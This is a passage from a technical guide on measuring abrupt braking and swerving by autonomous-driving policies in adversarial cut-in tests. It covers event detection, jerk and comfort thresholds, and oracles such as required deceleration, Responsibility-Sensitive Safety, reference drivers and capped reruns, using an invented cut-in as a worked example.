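The mean deceleration then sets the grade, from mild (0.15 g) through moderate (0.25 g) to severe (0.40 g), where g is 9.81 m/s². The trigger is low, about one sixth of the deceleration needed for the mild grade, so it catches the whole event, including the gentle start and end. With a trigger of 4 m/s², the recorded event would begin when the car was already braking hard, and the measured duration and loss of speed would both be too small.

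Noise can also split one stop into several. Analysts usually correct this by joining neighbouring stretches separated by a short gap, perhaps 0.3 s or less. A longer limit could merge separate taps on the brake, which are a fault themselves because they suggest that the policy's output is switching rapidly between braking and coasting.

The onset, peak, duration and speed lost are worth storing for each event. In the invented cut-in, braking starts as the adversary enters the lane, peaks at 7 m/s², lasts 1.5 s and slows the test vehicle by 10.5 m/s. A 0.2 s tap of the brakes with the same peak slows it by only 1.4 m/s, which would give a driver behind far less trouble.

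The onset matters because the highest deceleration in a run, though convenient for ranking runs, doesn't show when the car braked. A tester who relied on it alone would blame the cut-in for a hard stop at a traffic light ten seconds later. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) distinguishes measures of danger that give a value for one moment from those that evaluate a whole scenario, and the same distinction applies to measures of braking.

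### Averaging windows

Many systems average acceleration over a short window before applying a threshold. Suppose a policy brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.2 s and then at 2 m/s² for 0.3 s. The average over that half-second is

(8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 4.4 m/s²

With a 0.2 s window, the peak is still 8 m/s². With a 1 s window that contains no other braking, it is 2.2 m/s². A limit of 4 m/s² would flag the first two measurements but not the third, although the vehicle's motion was the same in all three.

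The position of the window also matters. A sliding window, which moves forward one sample at a time, will capture the 4.4 m/s² average, but fixed half-second blocks may miss it. If the boundary between two blocks falls halfway through the sharp braking, the averages are 1.6 and 2.8 m/s², and neither would be flagged.

Averaging over the whole event causes a different problem, because an event can get a milder grade when the vehicle brakes for longer and loses more speed. The half-second event above has a mean of 0.45 g, which is severe by the grades of Fleischer and colleagues. If the policy goes on braking at 2 m/s² for another second, the mean falls to 2.8 m/s², or 0.29 g, and the event becomes moderate.

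None of this affects the invented cut-in much, because its braking is constant for 1.5 s and any shorter window gives the full 7 m/s². The window length mainly determines how many brief brake taps a test detects. Short windows are suited to finding unstable policy outputs, and longer ones to measuring the loss of speed that following traffic must handle. A tester who stores the unaveraged trace can apply both.

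### Telling a swerve from a bend

Steering is harder to judge than braking because every bend requires some. A vehicle following a lane of curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the bend, needs a lateral acceleration of v²κ simply to stay in that lane. Subtracting this from the measured value leaves the part that the road does not explain:

a_excess = v · ω − v² · κ

Both terms need the same sign convention, for instance positive to the left.

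A car taking a city corner with a radius of 30 m at 10 m/s needs a lateral acceleration of 3.3 m/s². Suppose another car, travelling at 25 m/s on a straight motorway, swerves 1 m sideways over 2 s, steering one way and then back. If its lateral acceleration follows a sine wave, the peak is about 1.6 m/s². Measured by raw lateral acceleration, the ordinary corner is about twice as severe as the swerve. Subtracting the acceleration needed to follow the road reduces the corner's score to zero and leaves the swerve's at about 1.6 m/s².

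Even an acceleration of 1.6 m/s² sounds mild, so testers also need to measure where the vehicle went. A car 1.9 m wide, centered in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so a 1 m swerve puts it 0.2 m into the next lane.

Gao and colleagues measure departure in two ways: the distance from the vehicle to the nearest point on a human driver's recorded path, and the difference between the vehicle's heading and the human's heading at that point. Because they use the nearest point, a vehicle that slows down but stays on the path has no deviation. Comparing positions at equal times would mix braking with swerving. In the invented cut-in, it would count the 7.9 m lost to braking as a departure, although the test vehicle never moved sideways.

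Which reference path to use depends on what the tester wants to measure. The lane centre is always available from the map, but measuring from it counts every deliberate lane change as a departure. A human driver's recorded path avoids this problem, but the human never met the adversary and might have moved aside too. A third option is the path the policy had planned just before the adversary moved. Departure from that path measures only how the policy changed course after that moment. Some policies output only steering and acceleration, so the tester must first convert those outputs into a path.

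Summary figures should also report braking and steering separately. Gao and colleagues compared a policy trained only by imitation with one that received four reinforcement-learning steps for every imitation step. The collision ratio fell from 0.229 to 0.089. Longitudinal jerk rose from 3.9 to 4.5, while lateral jerk fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Because the longitudinal values are some fifty times larger, a combined figure would have shown a rougher ride and hidden the drop in lateral jerk.

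### Published thresholds

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a successor to DriveIRL that searches ahead through possible speed changes and picks the most human-like result. The team used the same comfort limits as Phan-Minh and colleagues for their nuPlan simulations, and separate jerk thresholds for a more detailed simulator that runs the vehicle's whole software system.

| Source | Quantity | Threshold | Purpose |
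|---|---|---|---|
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Longitudinal acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² | Comfort score |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | Comfort score |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ | Comfort score |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Jerk in all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ | Comfort score |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s | Comfort score |
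| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | Comfort score |
| Tomov and colleagues | Braking jerk | 4.25 m/s³ | Counting brake taps |
| Tomov and colleagues | Longitudinal jerk | 5 m/s³ | Counting violations |
| Tomov and colleagues | Lateral jerk | 7 m/s³ | Counting violations |
| Fleischer and colleagues | Deceleration | 0.25 m/s² | Detecting a braking event |
| Fleischer and colleagues | Mean deceleration | 1.47, 2.45 and 3.92 m/s² | Grading it mild, moderate or severe |

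Phan-Minh and colleagues based their limits on expert human driving, then adjusted them to what worked in road tests on the Las Vegas Strip. The speed limit there was 15 m/s, and the car exceeded 9.64 m/s in fewer than a fifth of their recorded scenarios. The limits therefore describe comfortable driving in slow, dense city traffic, and applying them to a cut-in at 25 m/s is an extrapolation.

Some of the limits have no effect at higher speeds. In a steady turn, a yaw rate of 0.95 rad/s produces the maximum lateral acceleration of 4.89 m/s² at about 5 m/s, so at any higher speed the vehicle reaches the lateral acceleration limit first. The 1 m motorway swerve stays within every limit in the table, with a peak lateral acceleration of 1.6 m/s², a peak lateral jerk of about 4.9 m/s³ and a peak yaw rate of about 0.06 rad/s. These thresholds would therefore miss the swerve, even though it takes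 the vehicle into the next lane.

For braking, the limits have the opposite fault, because they flag every emergency stop. A vehicle that keeps its jerk within 4.13 m/s³ needs 1.7 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is longer than the whole braking event in the invented cut-in. Comfort limits are good for picking out runs to examine more closely, but they don't distinguish a justified emergency stop from a pointless one.

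The terms used for braking are even less consistent than the numbers. Phan-Minh and colleagues use "hard brake" for 5.0 m/s² when they generate paths for their own vehicle and for 3.5 m/s² when they predict what other vehicles might do. A report of "hard braking" therefore gives little information unless it includes a deceleration value.

An average over a large benchmark can hide the relevant cases. Tomov and colleagues tested a version of DriveIRL with a safety filter, which removes paths likely to end in a collision. This version stayed within all the comfort limits 93% of the time across 7,051 nuPlan scenarios, but only 75% of the time on 134 difficult cut-ins. Without the filter, DriveIRL stayed within the limits 86% of the time on the same cut-ins, but collided in 34% of them, compared with 16% with the filter. In the more detailed simulator, the filtered planner stopped "too soon and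 too abruptly".

### Learning the threshold from people

A developer can ask people which stops felt harsh and train a classifier to reproduce their answers, instead of choosing a limit by hand. Tomov and colleagues did this for road tests in Las Vegas. Test staff in the vehicle marked harsh and mild cases of uncomfortable braking as they happened. A classifier trained on human labels of this kind then searched the recorded motion for both. The counts below are calculated from the miles per event reported in the paper.

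| Planner | Miles driven | Harsh, by staff | Harsh, by classifier | Mild, by staff | Mild, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without the human-likeness score | 115.8 | 19 | 13 | 41 | 16 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 1 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 24 | 18 | 27 | 5 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 30 | 28 | 21 | 17 |

Staff marked 86 harsh braking events and the classifier detected 74, but for mild braking the counts were 109 and 39. The ranking of the planners on mild braking also differed. Staff marked mild braking about four times as often per mile with DriveIRL as with TreeIRL, whereas DriveIRL was the smoothest of the four planners according to the classifier. The classifier looks usable for harsh braking and unreliable for mild braking, although the similar totals for harsh braking do not prove that staff and the classifier identified the same events.

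A simple jerk threshold matched human judgement less well. Jerk exceeded the 4.25 m/s³ limit for brake taps about 580 times in the same 536 miles, while staff marked 195 cases of uncomfortable braking and another 111 of jerky driving, a category that included brake taps.

Staff labels are also imperfect because the safety driver sometimes took over and braked. Tomov and colleagues think sudden braking during these takeovers is probably the main reason DriveIRL felt less comfortable on the road than it had looked in simulation. Road logs need to record who was in control so that the safety driver's braking isn't attributed to the policy.

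### Planned and executed jerk

Most policies plan several seconds ahead, carry out only the first fraction of a second, and then plan again. The resulting drive can be rough even when each plan is smooth, because consecutive plans may not match.

Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, measured both. Their policy outputs 64 future accelerations and steering curvatures, covering 3.2 s, and replans 20 times a second. Planned jerk compares neighbouring accelerations within one plan:

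j_i = (a_{i+1} − a_i) × 20

Executed jerk compares the first acceleration of one plan with the first acceleration of the next:

j(t) = (a_1(t+1) − a_1(t)) × 20

Averaged over the kinds of city scene used in training, planned jerk was 0.07 m/s³ and executed jerk was 1.32 m/s³, about 19 times as much. The paper describes the gap as "nearly two orders of magnitude", but every pair of figures in its results differs by a factor of 18 to 20. The policy makes each plan from a single snapshot of the scene, with no memory of the last one, so small changes in its input lead to slightly different plans. At 20 plans a second, a change of only 0.066 m/s² between the first accelerations of consecutive plans is enough to produce a jerk of 1.32 m/s³.

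Both figures average absolute values over whole episodes, so a single violent response barely changes them. A burst of 20 m/s³ lasting 0.3 s adds only 0.3 m/s³ to the average of a 20 s episode. This policy was also trained on accelerations between −3 and 2 m/s², so its braking would probably never exceed a limit of 4.05 m/s². Peak executed jerk would be a better measure of abrupt responses.

"Executed" here still refers to commands, and the vehicle's motion may differ from them. Tomov and colleagues describe how a delay could turn gentle braking commands into a harsh stop. The planner that used search alone began to brake gradually, starting each new plan from the state that its previous command should have produced. A slower program downstream converted the plans into paths that the car could follow. While that program was processing one plan, the search ran several more times, adding braking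 each time until it reached its maximum of 7 m/s². The next plan that the program processed then called for sudden hard braking.

They only suspect this explanation, but the road results fit it. The planner had 12 harsh braking events in 62 miles with the slow program and 7 in 64 miles with a faster one. DriveIRL, which plans from the vehicle's measured position, instead had fewer events with the slow program (1 in 41 miles) than with the fast one (4 in 35 miles). All of these counts are small.

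A tester should first measure how abruptly the vehicle actually moves, because that is what affects other road users. Recording the policy's plans and commands as well helps to find the cause. An abrupt plan points to the policy's decision, smooth plans with jerky commands point to disagreement between plans, and smooth commands with a harsh stop point to the software or hardware that carries out the commands.

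### Running the encounter with and without the adversary

A hard stop during a cut-in is not necessarily a response to the cut-in. The policy may have been slowing for an exit, or it may brake at that spot every time because of an error in the map. A paired run separates these possibilities. The tester starts two simulations from the same state, lets the adversary cut in during one of them, and subtracts:

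a_provoked(t) = a_with(t) − a_without(t)

In the invented cut-in, if the policy holds 25 m/s when nobody cuts in, the adversary provoked all 7 m/s² of the braking. If the policy was already slowing at 2 m/s² for an exit, the adversary provoked 5 m/s² of the braking and 7.5 m/s of the 10.5 m/s loss in speed. The baseline can be subtracted in the same way for lateral position and steering. Geng and colleagues already run each scene once with unaltered traffic to plan their attack, and that run could also serve as the baseline.

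Keeping the adversary in the baseline, at 22 m/s and in its own lane, isolates the effect of the merge. Deleting it would remove both the merge and the car in the next lane, and the car's presence alone might change how the policy behaves.

The two runs must also match in everything else. Some policies generate their output from random noise and can respond differently to identical scenes. Ceresini and colleagues avoid this by starting from the same values every time. Where that isn't possible, a tester can repeat both versions many times and compare the two sets of results. Running the baseline twice also helps, since any difference between those runs shows how much variation comes from the simulator or the policy's randomness.

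The comparison is most reliable at the beginning. After one test vehicle brakes hard, the positions of the vehicles in the two runs grow further apart, and soon one may be in a bend while the other is still on the straight. Comparing them at the same place on the road, instead of at the same time, removes the effect of the bend, but they reach that place at different times and may face different traffic.

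### Smooth responses that are still wrong

Every measure so far, apart from departure from a path, detects sharp changes in motion, but a policy can respond wrongly without making any. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, tested three trained policies on an Audi Q8 at intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. The policies predicted a path for the car from 97 numbers describing its motion, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, but they did not control the car. The attack changed each number by up to 0.05 to push the predicted path as far as possible from the correct one.

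Without the attack, the average error along the predicted path was below 0.08 m for all three policies. Under the strongest attack, the predicted end point was off by between 5.2 and 8.0 m. In the worst cases, the paths left the lane, curved too tightly or overshot the exit of a turn, but many remained smooth. A path can end 8 m off without abrupt braking or swerving. The recordings have ten samples a second, so the 20 predicted steps should cover about 2 s. In that time, a steady acceleration of 4 m/s², which is within the comfort limits for both braking and lateral acceleration, shifts a vehicle 8 m from where it would otherwise have been.

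The attack differs greatly from a cut-in because it changed the policy's input directly, and no road user could produce most of those changes by driving differently. The test was also open-loop. Mohan and colleagues judged smoothness by looking at the failed paths and report no jerk figures. The experiment therefore shows that a trained policy can fail smoothly, but not how often adversarial traffic provokes such failures.

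A plainer example comes from Phan-Minh and colleagues, who tested a baseline that follows its lane at constant speed whatever happens. It scored 0.992 for comfort, higher than the human driver's 0.984, but ran into a vehicle ahead in 16% of the test scenes. In the invented cut-in, a policy like that would close the 15 m gap at 3 m/s and hit the adversary after 5 s, with no braking, steering or jerk before contact.

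## Deciding whether the response was warranted

Hard braking is sometimes the right response. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car must brake at at least 6.7 m/s² to stop in time. A comfort threshold would flag that stop along with the 7 m/s² braking in the invented cut-in. To tell them apart, a tester needs an oracle, the software-testing term for a rule for deciding whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. The available oracles are based on different assumptions about what the other road user might do next, and they give different results for the invented cut-in.

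### Required deceleration and time to collision

The simplest oracle compares the policy's braking with the required deceleration. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, this is

b_req = (v_r − v_f)² / 2d

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles and d is the gap between them. In the invented cut-in, the test vehicle closes at 3 m/s over 15 m, so it needs 3² / (2 × 15) = 0.3 m/s². The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, or 5 s. The policy under test braked at 7 m/s², about 23 times the required value, and lost 10.5 m/s when a loss of 3 m/s would have matched the adversary's speed.

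If the front vehicle is also braking, its deceleration must be added to the requirement. An adversary braking at 2 m/s² raises the requirement to 2.3 m/s². The sum is too high if the front vehicle stops before the speeds match, because the formula then treats it as reversing towards the test vehicle. For an adversary braking at 6 m/s², the sum gives 6.3 m/s², whereas comparing the two vehicles' stopping distances gives about 5.6 m/s².

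Required deceleration also leaves no margin. A test vehicle that braked at exactly 0.3 m/s² would take 10 s to match the adversary's speed and would end up touching its bumper. Westhofen and colleagues describe a variant, deceleration to safety time, that keeps a gap of t_s seconds:

b = (v_r − v_f)² / 2(d − v_f · t_s)

For the cut-in, a safety time t_s of 0.5 s requires braking at 1.1 m/s², and 0.65 s requires 6.4 m/s². A safety time of 0.7 s gives no valid answer because the adversary merged less than 0.7 s ahead. A tester could justify almost any braking by adjusting t_s, so this variant is a poor oracle for close cut-ins.

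A driver doesn't have to restore the full gap at once, however. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) reproduces a draft EU regulation on automated vehicles. If a cut-in reduces the vehicle's following distance, the draft requires the vehicle to restore it "at the next available opportunity". Suppose the test vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² down to 20 m/s and holds that speed. The gap never falls below 10.5 m, and after about 21 s it reaches 44 m, the distance the adversary travels in 2 s.

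Time to collision has a different weakness, since it depends on the difference between the vehicles' speeds but does not account for how fast they are travelling. The draft regulation required a time to collision of at least 4 s between an automated vehicle that had just changed lane and a vehicle approaching from behind. Elli and Weast point out that a closing speed of 1 m/s therefore requires a gap of 4 m, whether the vehicles are travelling at 5 and 4 m/s or at 25 and 24 m/s. The required gap is zero when the speeds are equal.

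Neither measure is meaningful unless the other vehicle is in the way. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) calculated the braking demanded by cars that detection systems had missed in nuScenes recordings. Its filter checked whether a collision was physically possible but ignored lanes. Roughly 90% of the missed cars with a critical braking demand were off the recording vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 m.

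The tester also has to choose when to take the measurement. In a hypothetical run, a policy holds 25 m/s for 4.8 s after the cut-in. By then the gap has shrunk to 0.6 m and the required deceleration has risen to 7.5 m/s², so an emergency stop looks warranted, although the policy's own delay created the emergency. Calculating the required deceleration both when the adversary enters the lane and when braking starts reveals this delay. The lowest time to collision over the whole run is less useful, because the policy's response changes it.

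### Brake and steer threat numbers

The brake threat number is the deceleration required to avoid a collision divided by the maximum deceleration available. The steer threat number is the same ratio for lateral acceleration. When either number is 1 or above, the corresponding manoeuvre alone can no longer prevent a collision.

If the test vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², the brake threat number for the invented cut-in is 0.3 / 8, or about 0.04. For steering, suppose both cars are 1.9 m wide and in line with each other. The test vehicle must move 1.9 m sideways within the 5 s to collision:

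a_lat = 2 × 1.9 / 5² = 0.15 m/s²

With 5 m/s² of lateral acceleration available, the steer threat number is 0.03. A swerve peaking at 1.6 m/s², like the one in the earlier motorway example, would be about ten times as strong as necessary.

The two numbers are most useful together. If the brake threat number is above 1 and the steer threat number is low, an abrupt swerve may be the only good response, and a tester who looked only at braking would wrongly flag the swerve. Kaul and colleagues describe a case where a detector missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 38 frames. The required braking reached their cap of 10 m/s², while steering around the car required only about 0.5 m/s².

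However, the steer threat number doesn't include a check that the next lane is free. Moving 1.9 m sideways from the centre of a 3.5 m lane puts the test vehicle 1.1 m into the next lane. The calculation also ends as soon as the cars clear each other, when the test vehicle is still moving sideways at 0.76 m/s and needs more room to straighten up.

The brake threat number depends on grip. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it doubles. It is also unreliable at very low speed. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of an emergency-braking monitor that relies partly on this number and on the time left before full braking must begin. In tests with a braking vehicle ahead, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The misses were slow approaches to a stopped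 vehicle, in which both measures stayed below their activation thresholds until contact. At 1 m/s, with 7.5 m/s² of braking available, the brake threat number reaches 1 only when the gap is down to 7 cm. A tester who relied on the number would therefore class sensible braking in a car park as unwarranted.

### Measuring the excess

Once a tester has an estimate of what was required, the next step is to measure how far the response exceeded it. Kaul and colleagues propose False Speed Reduction for phantoms, which are objects that a perception system reports although nothing is there. For each frame in which the phantom persists, they calculate the braking it would demand:

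b_i = (v − v_p)² / 2(R − (v − v_p) · t)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v_p and R are the phantom's speed and distance, and t is a reaction time of 0.3 s. False Speed Reduction is the average of b_i over the frames that require braking, multiplied by the phantom's duration. In one recording, a phantom about 20 m ahead lasted 19 s. It never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but its False Speed Reduction was 7.2 m/s.

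All braking for a phantom is unnecessary, so all of it counts as excess. With a real adversary, the tester must first subtract the speed the vehicle had to lose, and must account for the adversary accelerating or braking. Kaul and colleagues assume that phantoms move at constant speed. They do include acceleration in their companion measure for missed objects, Maximum Deceleration Rate, which records the highest deceleration required in any frame.

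The calculated demand also has to account for the braking that the policy has already applied. Kaul and colleagues use recordings in which the vehicle never responds to the phantom, so each frame adds to the total as if no earlier braking had happened. Their largest total is 200 m/s, several times any normal road speed. A closed-loop simulation avoids this problem because its log includes the vehicle's real loss of speed.

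With these changes, the excess speed loss in the invented cut-in is 10.5 − 3 = 7.5 m/s. The test vehicle matches the adversary's speed 0.43 s after braking begins and loses the remaining 7.5 m/s over the next 1.07 s, while the adversary is already pulling away. Kaul and colleagues place any phantom with a value above 5 m/s in their most severe category. That limit may be too strict for a car that has just merged, since losing some extra speed helps rebuild the gap.

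A tester should also report the peak excess, here 6.7 m/s², because a total over time can be higher for long, gentle braking than for short, hard braking. In one scene, a phantom that required 1.46 m/s² for 24 frames scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for three frames scored 9.5 m/s. The second case is more worrying when testing for abrupt responses.

*MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule in simulated motorway tests. It counts braking as unnecessary if a vehicle's speed drops by more than 5 km/h between consecutive frames and no other vehicle is within 50 m. The rule suits an empty road and doesn't require estimating how much braking was needed.

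The rule would miss the invented cut-in because the adversary is only 15 m away. Even without the adversary, the third car, 20 m behind, would be enough to excuse the braking. The speed condition also fails. At about ten frames a second, a drop of 5 km/h per frame means a deceleration of about 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Braking at 7 m/s² removes only 2.5 km/h per frame. Outside an empty motorway, the rule could also produce false alarms, because a pedestrian or a red light doesn't count as another vehicle.

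### Reference drivers

A tester can compare the policy with a reference driver instead of calculating a minimum. In 2022, Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* introduced a model of such a driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict." No real driver is that consistent, so Waymo treats the model as a demanding benchmark.

Waymo's model combines an evasive manoeuvre with a response time that varies with the situation. Laboratory studies usually time a person's reaction from a clear signal, such as a brake light, but a gradual cut-in has no obvious starting point. Waymo starts timing when events begin to violate the driver's expectations. The more slowly the violation develops, the later the modelled response. According to Waymo, methods that ignore urgency predict responses that are too slow in fast-developing situations and too quick in slow ones.

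Waymo tested NIEON on simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When the simulated vehicle had to respond to a conflict, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's own driving system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The shares of collisions prevented equal five eighths and six eighths, so the number of crashes may have been small. Waymo later described using NIEON to assess new software releases in a large set of scenarios drawn from test tracks, crash records and its own driving.

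These comparisons count collisions and injuries, so they don't penalize a system for braking far harder than NIEON. To find unwarranted responses, a tester would have to compare the braking itself. For the invented cut-in, the conclusion barely depends on the reference driver's reaction time. A driver would need to brake at 0.38 m/s² after doing nothing for 1 s, or at 0.75 m/s² after doing nothing for 3 s.

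Reaction time strongly affects the braking required in more urgent encounters. A vehicle closing at 10 m/s with a 20 m gap must brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision if it responds at once, but a reference driver with a 1 s reaction time must brake at 5 m/s². A policy that responds immediately and brakes at 5 m/s² would match the reference driver, even though it braked twice as hard as it needed to. Comparison with a human reference driver can therefore miss overreaction by a policy that reacts faster than a human.

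Regulators use reference drivers too. UN Regulation 157, which sets international approval rules for automated lane keeping, includes models of a competent and careful driver to separate the cut-in collisions a system must prevent from those it may fail to prevent. The EU draft examined by Elli and Weast expresses a similar idea as a single condition. A system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, once the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, is at least

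(v_r − v_f) / 2a + τ / 2 + τ_reaction

where a is the system's braking, τ the time the braking takes to build up, and τ_reaction the time before it starts. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s before the cut-in.

For the invented cut-in, braking at 6 m/s² makes the first term 0.25 s. Even if the delays added a second, the limit would be 1.25 s, far below the actual 5 s. A collision would therefore be inexcusable, but the condition puts no upper limit on the braking used to prevent one. Another clause in the draft forbids harsh braking and steering except in an emergency but, as Elli and Weast note, does not define "harsh".

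### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Elli and Weast recommend filling such gaps with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the safe-distance rules that Ruan and colleagues simplified for their feasibility score. They have an interest in the outcome, since both worked for Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye developed the rules. The full version requires a following distance of

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½αρ² + (v_r + αρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

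The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to α during its response time ρ, and must then brake at b_min or harder. The front vehicle may brake at up to b_max at any moment. With ρ = 0.5 s, α = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the invented cut-in requires a gap of 67 m. The simplified version, which assumed an instant response and equal braking of 8 m/s², required 8.8 m. The actual gap of 15 m is therefore safe under the simplified assumptions but dangerous under the fuller ones.

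A situation is dangerous when the following distance and the sideways distance between two vehicles are both too small. The correct response depends on which distance became too small last. If it was the following distance, the vehicle should brake at b_min or harder. If it was the sideways distance, Elli and Weast say the vehicle should move sideways, because the other car may have cut in too close for braking to work.

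In the invented cut-in, the adversary was already less than 67 m ahead while still in the next lane, so the lateral margin was the last to be violated. The rule therefore requires a lateral manoeuvre, although gentle braking would have avoided contact if the adversary had kept its speed. If a tester applied the braking rule instead, the policy's braking at 7 m/s² would pass, because b_min sets only a minimum deceleration.

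Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is therefore better at finding responses that are too weak than ones that are too strong. It can still help identify some overreactions, because abrupt braking or swerving is hard to defend when both margins to every road user are intact. This check needs some care, though, since Westhofen and colleagues report that the rules miss certain cases involving road surface, slopes and uncertain perception.

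Elli and Weast also derive a time-to-collision limit from these rules, (v_r + v_f) / (2b) + ρ. With braking of 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s, the limit for the invented cut-in is 4.4 s, so the actual 5 s passes. With the same values and no acceleration during the response time, the distance formula requires 24 m, which corresponds to 8.1 s, so the cut-in fails. The results differ because adding ρ accounts only for the gap that closes at constant speed during the response time, which assumes that the front vehicle does not brake until the rear one does. Testers should therefore use the distance formula.

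### Rerunning the encounter with braking capped

A simulator allows a more direct check. The tester repeats the encounter with the policy's braking capped and sees whether the test vehicle still avoids a collision:

1. Restore the simulation to the moment before the policy responded.
2. Replay the adversary's recorded motion and let the policy drive, but limit its braking to a chosen cap.
3. Record any contact and the smallest gap.
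4. Repeat with different caps to find the lowest one that keeps an acceptable gap.

This gives a required deceleration without assuming constant speeds or a straight road. In the invented cut-in, if the policy brakes at the cap until it matches the adversary's speed, the reruns would produce the following gaps.

| Braking cap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s² | 0 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 6.0 m |
| 1 m/s² | 10.5 m |
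| 2 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| 7 m/s² | 14.4 m |

Raising the deceleration cap from 2 to 7 m/s² gains only 1.6 m. This distance is easier to discuss with engineers than a ratio of decelerations because it measures what the extra braking achieved.

Pan and colleagues label their test encounters using two reruns. In the first, the vehicle never brakes, and if it collides, they label the encounter dangerous. In the second, the vehicle brakes as early as it could reasonably respond, with a delay of 0.2 s before deceleration builds towards 7.5 m/s². If it still collides, they class the collision as unavoidable. A capped rerun lies between these two.

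The adversary should repeat its recorded motion in these reruns, because an adaptive search would exploit the gentler braking and create a different encounter. However, a replayed adversary cannot react to the test vehicle, which by then is closer than in the original run. The policy may also compensate for slowing less than it commanded by braking for longer or steering. Testers should log what it does. When the original response was a swerve, they should run the same check with a cap on steering.

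### Comparing near-identical encounters

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is. In metamorphic testing, they instead run the program on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. For a driving policy, the inputs are encounters that differ in one respect, and the tester specifies how the response may change.

Several such relations apply to a cut-in. The policy should not brake harder if the only change is that the adversary merges further ahead or travels faster. A parked car well clear of the road should not affect the policy's behaviour, and the testing tool PlanFuzz uses this idea as an oracle.

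The policy in the earlier example brakes at 7 m/s² when the gap is 15 m and at 1 m/s² when it is 15.5 m. The required deceleration falls only from 0.30 to 0.29 m/s², so the response changes sevenfold when the requirement changes by 3%. A tester can find such jumps by varying the gap from 10 to 30 m in steps of half a metre, which takes 41 runs, and plotting peak braking against the gap.

This method can detect only inconsistency, so a policy that brakes at 7 m/s² for every gap between 10 and 30 m satisfies all three relations. When a relation fails, the tester still needs another oracle to decide which of the two responses was wrong. Policies with partly random output again need repeated runs.

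### The hindsight objection

Required deceleration and capped reruns both use the adversary's later motion, which was not available to the policy when it began to brake. A car drifting towards the lane line may straighten up or cross it. If it straightens up, any braking looks excessive afterwards. A developer who then trains the policy to brake less may remove braking that would prevent a crash when another car does cross the line.

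In the invented cut-in, the right amount of braking depends heavily on what the adversary does after entering the lane.

| Adversary's braking on entering the lane | Required if the test vehicle responds at once | Required after a delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 2 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| 4 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 8 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² | 9.5 m/s² |

If the adversary made an emergency stop, braking at 7 m/s² would be almost exactly right if the policy responded immediately, but too weak if it responded half a second later. One could therefore reasonably defend the braking as a precaution against such a stop.

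The vehicle ahead could make an emergency stop at any time, in any traffic. A policy that braked at 7 m/s² whenever the vehicle ahead might do so could hardly follow another car. Hard braking is justified only if some sign suggests that an emergency is likely, such as brake lights, a queue ahead or erratic steering.

The policy receives new observations many times a second, so it can also brake moderately at first and adjust as the adversary's behavior becomes clearer. By the time the speeds match, it has observed the adversary holding a steady speed for 0.43 s. Some danger remains, since an emergency stop at that point would still require 5.4 m/s² with an immediate response. Uncertainty about the adversary may justify braking at 7 m/s² for the first few tenths of a second, but the case for continuing to brake that hard is much weaker.

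A fairer oracle would use only the information available when the response began. The tester could give a traffic prediction model the scene up to that moment, generate perhaps 1,000 possible continuations, and calculate the deceleration required to avoid a collision in each. The response is warranted if it is no stronger than the braking that would be enough in a chosen share of them.

The share of continuations that a response must cover is a decision about acceptable risk. Suppose the adversary holds its speed in 995 of 1,000 continuations and makes an emergency stop in the other five. Covering 99% of them requires braking at 0.3 m/s², while covering 99.9% requires 6.9 m/s². Braking that hard also endangers the car behind, so covering a higher share isn't automatically safer.

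Waymo's research on surprise takes a similar approach. James (2023), in *Waymo*, interviewed Azadeh Dinparastdjadid, a senior researcher at the company, who described surprise as a violation of expectations. Her team measures it with MultiPath, a model that predicts what road users are likely to do. The further the observed behaviour departs from those predictions, the more surprising it is. She lists evaluating human and autonomous driving among the measure's uses.

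When the policy responds unexpectedly, the tester would measure how surprising the adversary's behaviour was just before the policy reacted. If the adversary was behaving as the model predicted, its behaviour gave the policy little reason to brake abruptly. A strong response is easier to justify if the adversary suddenly swerved across the lane line, even if it then straightened up.

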